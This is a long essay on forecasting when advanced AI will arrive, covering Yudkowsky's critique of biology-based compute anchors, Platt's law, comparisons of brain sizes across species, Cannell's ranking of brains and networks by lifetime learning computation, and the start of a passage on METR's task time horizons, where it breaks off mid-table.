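Yudkowsky argues that brains and machines are hard to compare because they use computation as differently as they use energy. He illustrates this with an absurd forecast that AI will perhaps arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, since a brain runs on about that much power. People reject this forecast because they know that neurons and chips use energy differently. He argues that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about it.

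A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps in a quick act of perception. It makes up for this by performing an enormous number of operations in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one without doing more operations in total, but the reverse isn't true in general. Some jobs that take a brain a lot of computation might therefore take a computer much less.

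In Quanta Magazine (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb agrees that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks and "aren't wired up like that at all". But we can't tell from the different wiring which of the two needs more computation, or how much more. Yudkowsky adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. One commenter thought the brain was close to the practical limits of efficiency. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the brain could waste energy on each operation without performing more operations than it needs.

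### A requirement that moves

The crossing-date formula treats the computing power needed for AI as fixed. Yudkowsky says this requirement falls as researchers learn more, and AI arrives when the rising supply of hardware meets it. Forecasters can plot only the hardware supply. He compares this to knowing his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date without knowing the current minimum.

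Knowing more about how to design minds can greatly reduce the computation required. Someone who knew nothing about it might have to repeat evolution, which the imaginary stranger estimates would take 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, has already cut that number by ten orders of magnitude.

Cotra allowed for better methods by halving the computing power required every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past, where it seemed to imply that researchers limited to the techniques of 2006 could match any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He thought this was plainly false, because the older techniques could not have used the extra power. In 2007 the winning submission to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, combined 107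 models. Nobody then had a standard way to get better results by putting the same effort into one much larger model.

A defender might reply that a biological figure is the only guide available, so an uncertain forecaster should stay close to it. Yudkowsky answers that uncertainty doesn't favour any particular date. A forecast that may sound modest can be very confident. For example, if the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, a median arrival 50,000 years away implies almost 99% confidence that it won't arrive in the next thousand years.

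### Why he rejects even an upper limit

The imaginary Open Philanthropy's better objection is that even if a biological estimate can't give the date of AI, it might still set an upper limit on the computation AI could need. Yudkowsky replied that the estimate sets such a limit only if the method behind it would work. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which had not yet been released.

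His reply shows a trade-off between a safe limit and a useful one. There is most reason to expect repeating evolution to work, but if only chip prices improved, even Cotra's estimate of the computation needed would be unaffordable until after 2100. Her estimates for brain-sized networks give dates that people can plan around, but in 2020 nobody knew whether training such a network would produce anything like human intelligence.

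Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's dates were too late. His imaginary opponents object that he can't call an estimate uninformative and also say that it is predictably too high. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this and separates the two claims. He argues that the estimate, on its own terms, is very little help in predicting when AI will arrive, and that his own understanding of AI leads him to expect it sooner.

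He expected it sooner because researchers have strong incentives to find methods that need less computation and rarely forget those they find. For readers who insist on using biology, he suggested imagining a range from the computation of all evolution down to that of a single brain. As knowledge grows, the least computation known to be enough to build AI should fall from the first towards the second. But he regarded this as a way to persuade people who had already made a mistake, and did not trust it to produce dates.

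Yudkowsky refused to give his own median, though he admitted he acted as if it were well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten mentions that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Alexander thought it was harder to argue that the forecast was too late than too early, because earlier forecasters had mostly expected AI too soon. A new approach might also need more computation than the old one, as deep learning had.

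### Always thirty years away

Before discussing the details of the 2020 report, Yudkowsky asks whether it happens to put AI about thirty years away. It does, and he cites Platt's law, a generalisation by Charles Platt that forecasters always expect strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. The writer Vernor Vinge referred to it in a 1993 speech, which itself promised the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. (Vinge also gave a range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.)

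Some of the best-known forecasts fit the law loosely:

| Forecast | Made | Expected | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, truly smart machines | 1978 | 2010 | 32 |
| Moravec, $10 million computer matching a brain | 1988 | 2010 | 22 |
| Vinge, superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky, self-improving AI | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer matching a brain | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |
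| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Cotra, revised | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Crox, human-level AI | 2025 | 2030 | 5 |

The first six forecasts average 26 years, but two of those dates are for hardware. A few famous forecasts are also a poor sample. AI Impacts had collected a much larger set, and a commenter, Matthew Barnett, drew Platt's law across a chart of it. The match looked good by eye, but Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, suspected that people were ignoring the outliers, so Barnett fitted a regression line. The line did not match the law very closely, and it implied that a forecast made when Cotra wrote should have put AI more than thirty years away.

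Barnett then dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, a step he called arbitrary. The fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. But this cut-off favours short waits, especially in recent forecasts. It keeps a 1960 forecast of 130 years but excludes a 2020 forecast of 90 years. Alexander thought the average predicted date had moved about a year later each year since 1960, but not obviously since 1980.

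With a fixed requirement and a steady doubling time, the crossing-date formula gives the same calendar year whenever someone applies it, so it doesn't produce this pattern by itself. The date moves later only if hardware progress slows or forecasters change their inputs. Moravec raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, and Cotra replaced the computation needed to run a brain-sized system with the far larger amount needed to train one. Both had good reasons, but a forecaster who wanted a respectable date could have justified such changes too.

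The law that forecasts put AI about thirty years away has not held since 2022. Cotra's revision shortened the estimate to 18 years, and Crox's update shortened it to five. Yudkowsky had predicted that when AI was two years away, someone would still be publishing a biological estimate of thirty years. That could still happen, but such an estimate would no longer be typical.

### A limit rather than a date

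Karnofsky replied later in December 2021 that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption the report doesn't make, namely that developers will build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra had estimated when somebody could afford one expensive route, and argued that by then somebody might well have succeeded "through that route or any cheaper route". A new approach that needs less computation would therefore make AI arrive sooner without invalidating that date as an upper limit.

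This is a fair account of her reasoning, but she also treated her dates as a central estimate. She judged that possible delays roughly offset the chance of a route that needs less computation. Yudkowsky was therefore right to criticise the dates as a central estimate and not only as a limit.

The limit also depends on the computation-heavy route working. Karnofsky did not think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he thought something fairly close to it probably would be, with huge amounts of computation and decades of further improvements. Yudkowsky thought the design would probably fail. This was a disagreement about how neural networks would behave, which experiments could help settle.

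Karnofsky also addressed the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He said he would study power consumption in the same way if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and if they were only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power. He thought something like this was true of computation, though not of watts, and that extra power would mainly be used for more computation anyway. His answer makes the choice of quantity depend on evidence, and so avoids Yudkowsky's charge that the method would justify any comparison. But a quantity can be a good guide to AI progress even if AI doesn't match the brain on reaching the brain's level of it.

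Karnofsky thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 deserved credit. Most people then would have said that such AI was nowhere near. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, which Karnofsky took to be roughly Yudkowsky's own expectation, Moravec's forecast was impressively close for its time. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano asked which other method had done better, and Yudkowsky named none. Yudkowsky advised people to admit ignorance and prepare to act with two years' warning or less. That may be sensible, but people still have to decide how much to invest in projects that take ten years.

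### Does hardware bring the ideas with it?

In the highest-rated comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Carl Shulman agreed that progress depends on computing power, human research and time. But he thought forecasters should give hardware the most attention, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few. He added that forecasts based on such inputs do relatively well by the modest standards of technology forecasting. He also thought some software improvements come from better hardware, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments.

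Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that a constant number of researchers can still produce a growing stock of ideas. Shulman replied that experiments running old and new software on old and new machines could separate the contributions of software and hardware, and that they tended to show a larger contribution from hardware. Kosoy, unconvinced, asked whether anyone could make a chatbot like Eliza, in the tradition of the simple scripted programs of the 1960s, compete with GPT-3 by giving it more computing power.

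Christiano described one of the experiments Shulman had in mind, which was on chess. With a program written about twenty years later, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With a 1995 program on the later hardware, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware mattered several times as much as software. But software mattered more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because practically no amount of computing power would have been enough to bring the 1995 program up to that standard.

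Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested as an explanation that each method has a range over which extra computation helps, and that the gains fall off steeply beyond it. In his view, old and new methods perform similarly within the old one's range, and a new method helps mostly by extending that range. Kosoy inferred that, on this view, researchers must find a suitable method soon after enough computing power becomes available. She found it suspicious that performance would follow one smooth curve across very different methods.

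Alexander was more convinced. In his 2022 assessment he said the report had affected his views at least a little, mainly because of Shulman's argument and Christiano's table comparing natural and artificial versions of the same function. The natural versions were usually better by a few orders of magnitude, although the results spanned five. But Cotra's median was so close to what Alexander already believed that he saw little need to change his mind.

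The chess results support Shulman on the importance of hardware. They also support Yudkowsky's claim that a forecaster can't express missing knowledge as a fixed multiple of computing power, because the same twenty years of ideas were equivalent to a fiftyfold increase in computing power on an old task and a far larger increase on a new one.

### Birds and spaceships

Yudkowsky uses the history of flight to show how hard timing is. Many people knew that machines would fly one day, but in 1901, two years before the first powered flight, some said it would take another fifty years. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, drew a more hopeful lesson in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), which answers the argument that AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient.

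He argued that evolution usually makes things complex, mysterious and efficient, even when a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes almost as well. Brains would look just as they do now even if transformative AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain. Their complexity is therefore almost no evidence that AI is hard to build.

Early aircraft designers needed engines that were powerful enough for their weight. They did not need to build flapping wings or work out how birds stay up for so long without flapping. According to Kokotajlo, comparing the power-to-weight ratios of engines and birds would have given a reasonable forecast. Every heavier-than-air flyer needs enough power for its weight, so the figure for birds is useful despite the differences between birds and aeroplanes.

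Alexander invented a case in which the same method fails. A Victorian scientist sees that the Moon travels through space and decides that ships will do so too once they are as large as the Moon. In 1858 the largest ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about 200 metres long, and the scientist assumes that ships double in length every 18 years. He takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, a tenth of its real size. That requires 10.8 doublings, so spaceships will arrive in 2052. (Alexander chose the numbers to land on Cotra's median.)

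The scientist's arithmetic is correct, but size is the wrong quantity, because making a ship longer doesn't make it fly. Alexander noted that computation is different because it can to some extent replace knowledge. Someone with enough computation and almost no understanding could in principle repeat evolution. That makes AI more like the aeroplane than the spaceship, though the argument doesn't establish how much knowledge a given amount of computation can replace.

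Kokotajlo's argument also has limits, because a feature of the brain is still evidence of difficulty if AI needs it and engineers are unlikely to achieve it soon. The strongest candidate is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words. A person who read four words a second through every waking hour would get through fewer than three billion words by age 32. One reason to expect the gap to last is that evolution may have built useful knowledge into the brain that engineers have to supply through training.

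An AI system could in principle be transformative even if it learns inefficiently, as long as its developers can supply enough data. But training on more examples takes more computation. Kokotajlo accepted that this strengthens the objection to early dates, because developers would have to succeed before much more computing power became available. The objection applies mainly to Cotra's lifetime anchor, because her estimates for neural networks already include the large amounts of data that existing models need.

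### What scaling has shown since 2021

Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT approach would soon stop improving now looks wrong. Grok 4's training used more than a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3's, and models kept gaining abilities over that range while remaining neural networks trained by gradient descent. Karnofsky expected more from this approach than Yudkowsky did, and Shulman expected computing power to drive progress, so these results support both of their views.

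Yudkowsky has a partial defence. He was talking about the exact GPT design with the training techniques of the time, and nobody has tested that combination at the scale of a brain. Developers have since changed both, and many recent gains came from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's dates were too late looks much better. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so this isn't settled, but Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier within two years of the report, and faster algorithmic progress has since moved other forecasts further. Yudkowsky had questioned the part of her model that later proved weakest. But he had mostly expected the change to come from new approaches, and much of it has come from rapid improvements within deep learning. He did allow for such improvements, and said even a fairly small one could overturn her figures.

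His main claim, that biology says little about the date, is harder to test. He wrote that if AI arrived as early as 2025, researchers might build it with methods they already knew, so the success of neural networks doesn't refute him. AI arriving in the early 2030s wouldn't vindicate the anchors either, since Crox had to lower the biological requirement 5,000-fold to get a date before 2030. The growth of computing power did help forecasters anticipate better models, but they didn't need an estimate of the brain's computation to use it.

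## Brain sizes across species read as steps of hardware growth

Yudkowsky distrusted predicted dates for AI based on the brain's computation, but he has also compared brains to argue that AI might pass very quickly from animal ability to human ability and beyond. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, and their brains have the same main parts, yet humans have been vastly more successful. He concludes that a modest improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in what it can do.

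Converting brain sizes into hardware growth makes that passage look short. According to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, an adult human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's 385. The human brain is therefore 3.5 times as large, which is 1.8 doublings. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* gives a mouse's brain as 0.6 grams, and a cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram. If ability depends on brain size, and hardware growth plays the part of brain growth, the waits are:

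| Step | Size ratio | Doublings | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 640 | 9.3 | 19 years | 4 years |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 years | 9 months |
| Mouse to human | 2,250 | 11.1 | 22 years | 4.8 years |

The last column, which uses the recent growth of training compute, is too optimistic even at that growth rate, because developers usually train larger networks on more data. If the data grow in proportion to the network, training compute grows with the square of the network's size, and every wait in that column doubles. Going from chimpanzee to human brain size would then take about a year and a half.

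### How human ancestors' brains grew

Evolution took about three million years to make the same step. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into a single series of 233 fossils. Biologists usually measure such growth in natural log units, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. One of the 14 studies, by Kenneth Beals and colleagues (1984), implies growth of 0.454 log units per million years, or a doubling every 1.5 million years. Gingerich found rates of 0.386 to 0.427 in four of the others. The combined series gives 0.416, or a doubling every 1.7 million years.

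That is about 20 times faster than Hanson's figure for the largest animal brains. Computers that double in power every two years are improving about 800,000 times faster than the brains of human ancestors grew, whereas Moravec's longer series gave a ratio of ten million. The ratio depends on which part of the evolutionary record a forecaster uses, so it can't serve as a fixed conversion rate between biological and engineering time.

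Part of the growth in brain size came with larger bodies. SciTechDaily's *New Study Rewrites the Story of How Humans Got Bigger* describes an analysis of 386 fossils in which average weight rose from about 40 kilograms in *Australopithecus* to 60 or more in *Homo erectus*. If brains grow with the 2/3 power of body size, as Hanson assumed, the added weight accounts for a 1.3-fold increase in brain size, out of a total increase of nearly fourfold.

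Researchers disagree about whether the growth was steady. Gingerich grouped the fossils into 100,000-year periods and found four phases. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, barely changed again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. If nearly all the growth happened in the second and fourth phases, brain size doubled roughly every 650,000 years during those phases.

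Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated changes within species from differences between them. They used 285 fossils, repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible family trees, and allowed for body size. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later species than in earlier ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. This contradicts the older view that brains jumped in size when new species appeared and then stayed the same.

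A 2026 study by Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati gives some support to the idea that brain growth paused for long periods. They compared six evolutionary models with measurements of 87 fossil skulls. SciTechDaily's *New Fossil Study Challenges the Classic Story of Human Evolution* reports that random change and long periods of stability explained the skulls better than steady selection for larger brains and smaller faces. But Hubbe and Harvati measured the shape of the whole skull, so they did not test brain volume directly.

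Someone who compares brain growth with hardware needs a reasonably constant rate, and none of these three studies supports one.

### Does a bigger brain mean a cleverer animal?

Hanson adjusted brain size for body size with a 2/3 power, which assumes that the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Biologists had assumed the same for more than a century. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that it is a curve. Above a certain body size, brain size increases more slowly with body size than a straight line predicts, so elephants and whales seemed to have small brains for their bodies partly because scientists had assumed a straight line.

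*Humans are the exception* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of about 1,500 species that found a general trend towards larger brains relative to body size in only three orders of mammals: primates, rodents and carnivores. Human brains had grown much faster than those of other mammals. A forecaster who treats growing brains as the normal course of evolution is therefore generalising from a few groups, and mostly from our own.

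Raw brain size is also a poor way to rank some animals. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that an African elephant's brain was about three times the size of a human one. On the scale in the table, that would put elephants three years of hardware growth ahead of us. The elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The rest of its brain had about 6 billion, while the human cerebral cortex alone has about 15 billion.

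Counting neurons in the cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, gives a more sensible ranking. A giraffe's cortex weighs about as much as a gorilla's, but according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, the giraffe's has only 1.7 billion neurons and the gorilla's has 8.9 billion. Neuron counts also help explain why ravens, which use tools and plan ahead, do so well with small brains. A raven has about 2.2 billion neurons and a cat 1.2 billion, although the cat's brain is larger. But ranking species by cortical neurons isn't fully reliable either, because the long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many as a person.

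Our extinct relatives are harder to test because nobody can watch them solve problems. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain size of about 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for both Neanderthals and modern humans, so brain size would not explain any difference in ability between them. *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, scarcely larger than a chimpanzee's.

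These comparisons suggest that brain size can be off by one or two doublings as a guide. That error hardly matters when comparing mice with humans, whose brains are 11 doublings apart in size. But it is as large as the whole step from chimpanzees to humans, which is the step that makes a sudden jump in AI seem likely.

### A larger primate brain, or a shared culture?

Some neuroscientists think that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the usual primate balance between the cortex and other regions. The human brain stands out for its number of neurons, which *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts at about 86 billion, compared with 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. If this view is right, human intelligence came mainly from more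 of the same material, and AI developers have reason to expect large gains from simply building bigger networks.

Some brain proportions differ between species, however. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. It also finds that the human neocortex as a whole is the size expected for a primate with such a large brain. The human brain may therefore have been partly rearranged as it grew, and the effects of size and rearrangement are hard to separate.

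The rival explanation is that language and culture made the difference, because they let people learn from what many earlier people discovered, whereas a chimpanzee learns mostly from its own experience. Recent human history strongly supports this. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the average human brain at its largest in the late Palaeolithic, at 1,499 millilitres. It has shrunk since then, while people invented farming, writing and computers, so brain growth cannot explain those inventions.

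The two explanations can also be combined. Larger brains may have made it possible to pass on skills reliably, and better skills may then have made still larger brains worth having. Püschel and colleagues found that growth accelerated, which they consider consistent with this kind of feedback.

If brain size made humans so much more capable than chimpanzees, an AI system at chimpanzee level might be only one or two hardware generations from human level. If culture made the difference, language models already have much of the benefit, because they train on human writing. They could still improve fast, but there would be no reason to expect a repeat of the jump that our ancestors made.

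Paul Christiano gives another reason to doubt such a jump. He argues that evolution was not selecting for human-like abilities during most of its history, so progress looked sudden once evolution began selecting for them. AI developers, by contrast, have always been trying to make their systems useful, so they would have noticed and used an easy route to greater ability much earlier.

### Where the human range begins and ends

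The second half of Yudkowsky's argument is about differences between people. He thinks forecasters wrongly imagine mice, chimpanzees, average people and Einstein as spaced about equally in intelligence. By any objective measure, he argues, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day.

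Scott Alexander found this convincing until he looked at the record of actual programs, which he discusses in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He had pointed to Go, where programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the world's best players within six months. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that Go programs had improved gradually before that, and that chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

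The chess record also shows that brain size is a poor measure of the range of human skill. As chess programs improved from beginner to world champion, the number of positions they searched rose ten-million-fold, or 23 doublings. Human players span the same range of skill, but human brains differ far less in size. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of half a doubling.

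He considered several ways to explain why programs take so long to cross the human range:

- Grace suggested that people vary because everyone carries slightly harmful mutations. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that tells an engineer little about how hard the machine was to design.
- Brains may be very powerful at what they evolved for and clumsy at chess. Alexander compares this to a child who has a fast gaming computer locked to *Minecraft* and builds a slow calculator out of the game's blocks.
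- A program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall score falls within the human range for a long time.
- The human range may really be enormous, with an average person nearer to a mouse than to Einstein.

Alexander thought the last of these fitted the data best, though it surprised him. As a rough check, he used the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). We can't tell from the quotient which comparison is right, and it also relies on a straight-line relationship that Venditti and colleagues have since rejected.

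If the range of human intelligence is wide, AI should take a long time to cross it, as it did in chess. But a wide range would also mean that evolution crossed an enormous distance between apes and humans in very little time. Alexander found this less comforting, because it suggests that a general intelligence is easy to enlarge once it exists. The biological evidence can therefore support either slow or sudden progress through the human range.

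### Cannell's ranking by lifetime learning

Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that brains run a general-purpose learning algorithm, proposed a better measure than size in 2022. He ranked brains and neural networks by the total computation they do while learning:

lifetime learning = operations per second × seconds of training

A honey bee has about a billion synapses and matures in about a million seconds. Cannell counts 100 operations a second for each synapse, which gives 10^17 operations by maturity. For a human, he assumes 10^16 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, which gives 10^25. Cotra's lifetime anchor began with a similar calculation, but she then multiplied the result by 10,000, which Cannell did not do.

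| Operations in training | Animal | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | *C. elegans* worm | |
| 4 × 10^15 | | DQN, which learned Atari games |
| 10^17 | Honey bee | |
| 5 × 10^17 | | AlexNet, image recognition |
| 10^19 | Lizard | |
| 5 × 10^20 | | AlphaGo |
| 2 × 10^21 | Cat | |
| 2 × 10^22 | Raven | |
| 5 × 10^22 | | VPT, which learned *Minecraft* |
| 3 × 10^23 | | GPT-3 |
| 10^25 | Human | |
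| 5 × 10^26 | | Grok 4 |

(Grok 4 came later and was not in Cannell's ranking.)

Including training time changes some animals' rankings a lot. Ravens rank about ten times above cats, mostly because Cannell assumes ravens take five times as long to mature. He also uses training time to explain why pilot whales don't rank above people, despite having more cortical neurons. They mature sooner and, he argues, have less to learn from in the open ocean.

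Cannell claimed that the total computation spent on learning should predict ability well among successful brains and networks, because evolution and markets both select against waste. He did not claim that computation is enough by itself. His table includes the mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which used about 5 × 10^28 operations, the equivalent of 5,000 human lifetimes, and learned nothing. He added that algorithms are rarely the bottleneck in AI, because coming up with ideas takes fewer resources than the computing needed to test them.

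He then extended the growth of training compute, slowing it to allow for physical limits on chips. The trend put AI at worm level in the mid-1990s, bee level between 2012 and 2016, raven level between 2016 and 2024, and human level between 2026 and 2032. After allowing for ways the trend might break, he estimated a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, would arrive by 2032. Kurzweil based his dates for insects, mice and humans on brain speed alone, without counting learning time.

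The human figure depends heavily on a conversion. Cannell estimated that the brain's synapses perform about 10^14 operations a second, since most are silent at any moment, then multiplied by a hundred because today's chips also process inactive connections. Without that step, the human total would be 10^23 operations, and GPT-3 would have passed it in 2020. At the recent growth rate of training compute, a hundredfold increase takes less than three years, so the conversion affects his ranking much more than his date.

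### What the commenters disputed

The ranking depends on judging which networks are about as intelligent as which animals, and readers disagreed with Cannell's judgements. He first wrote that VPT played *Minecraft* as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, who helped organise a *Minecraft* competition for AI, called this "wildly false", and Cannell changed the claim to say that VPT could craft diamond tools. Shah also rated VPT well below a cat. He thought VPT might have memorised common human strategies, and pointed out that a game is much less varied than the world a cat lives in. Cannell answered that many house cats see little more than the inside of one house, and that no cat could learn the long chain of steps needed to craft diamond tools.

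Another reader thought that Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on many tasks, was less capable than a lizard. Cannell would have put it closer to a raven. In his table, the two animals differ by a factor of 2,000 in lifetime learning, or 11 doublings. If two informed people can disagree that much about one system, the ranking can't strongly support the rule it is supposed to test. Cannell proposed asking a committee of experts to rank animals and networks by intelligence, but he used his own rankings.

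Cannell's argument was stronger when he compared parts of brains with networks that do the same job. Researchers have found that vision networks and language models develop internal patterns similar to those in the matching brain areas. He argued that Cotra's method, with its long training horizons, would have predicted that vision as good as a primate's was still years away, although networks already had it. A commenter otherwise sympathetic to Cotra's model agreed that this could be strong evidence for earlier dates, but wanted to see the full calculation.

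Cannell also claimed that successful learners have about as much memory as training data. In his table, this holds for GPT-3, with 3 × 10^12 bits of memory and 5 × 10^12 of data. It is less exact for humans, who have ten times as much data as memory, and it fails for bees and worms, where the ratios are 100 and 1,000. The same commenter found the idea interesting but was not convinced the fit was as good as Cannell believed.

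### Where recent models fall on the ranking

Grok 4's training in 2025 used about 50 times as many operations as Cannell estimates for a human lifetime. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2026 have used about 250 times the lifetime estimate. These models are still not more capable than people at everything, although a simple reading of the figures implies that they should be.

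Cannell told a commenter in 2022 that developers would train many models with far more computation than a brain uses, and that most people would agree they were not AGI, because general intelligence also needs the right design, goals and training environment. He forecast that the chance of success would rise gradually as projects passed the human figure. Passing that figure without reaching AGI therefore does not refute his forecast. But the ranking then gives only the computation at which AGI becomes possible, and the date depends on how soon developers meet these other requirements.

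A harder test of the model is coming soon. Cannell thought a lack of computation was unlikely to hold back a project that had several orders of magnitude more of it than a brain. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will pass that of a thousand human lifetimes in about 2027. If general intelligence still hasn't arrived a few years later, the cause will be the lack of something his ranking doesn't measure.

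Cannell expected AI to match human vision or language around 2024, give or take three years, which was a good forecast for language. He also expected AI about as intelligent as a raven by 2024, but no robot finds food, avoids predators and improvises tools as a wild raven does. He expected robots to lag because the chips that fit inside them can move data only about as fast as a bee's brain. This explanation is sensible, but it means that a single AI system can be far above a raven in one ability and far below it in another.

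### Why AI has no single rung on the ladder

Biologists have the same difficulty comparing animals. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns that primates can't meaningfully be called uniformly more intelligent than other mammals, because each species' brain suits its own way of life. Still, all animals have to move, find food and stay alive, which gives some basis for comparing them. That basis is missing for language models, which don't have to do any of these things.

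Shah and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested defining "dog-level AI" more strictly, as a network that could replace a dog's brain and control the dog's body about as well. They noted that such a network might be superhuman at many other things. Today's language models can write software and prove theorems but could not control a dog's body.

An average score hides a system's weakest skill. Alexander noticed this in 2017 with self-driving cars, which had faster reflexes than any driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road, so their overall ability seemed to fall somewhere in the human range. A small improvement in its weakest skill could make such a car much more useful, but even much faster reflexes wouldn't help. When a job needs every skill at once, AI can't do it until the weakest skill is good enough, and comparing total computation can't identify which skill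 that is.

The calculation at the start of this section also needs a year in which AI was at chimpanzee level. There has been no such year, because AI gained its abilities in a different order from animals, which also upset Moravec's timetable for robots. Without a starting year, neither estimate of the time from chimpanzee to human (nine months or 3.6 years) gives a date for human-level AI.

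## Doubling times measured on AI systems themselves

Forecasters can measure AI on human work instead of matching it with an animal. Epoch AI moved in this direction in 2023 with its Direct Approach, which forecasts from computing power without any biological reference point, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, went further in 2025 by extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the resulting chart with Moore's law and describes researchers and Wall Street investors searching it for signs that the boom is slowing or accelerating.

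*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the AI can do. The paper lists Cotra's report among the measure's forerunners, but the time horizon is different from her horizon length, which concerns feedback during training.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, such as converting data from one format to another, which takes 56 minutes. The other seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. To time the tasks, METR used more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, and recorded how long the successful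 ones took.

The team then tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, running each one about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. They plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and calculated the doubling time from the slope of the line.

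Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. If the same curve held at the extremes, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of three or four minutes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

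### Seven months, four months or three

The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and estimated the trend again:

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
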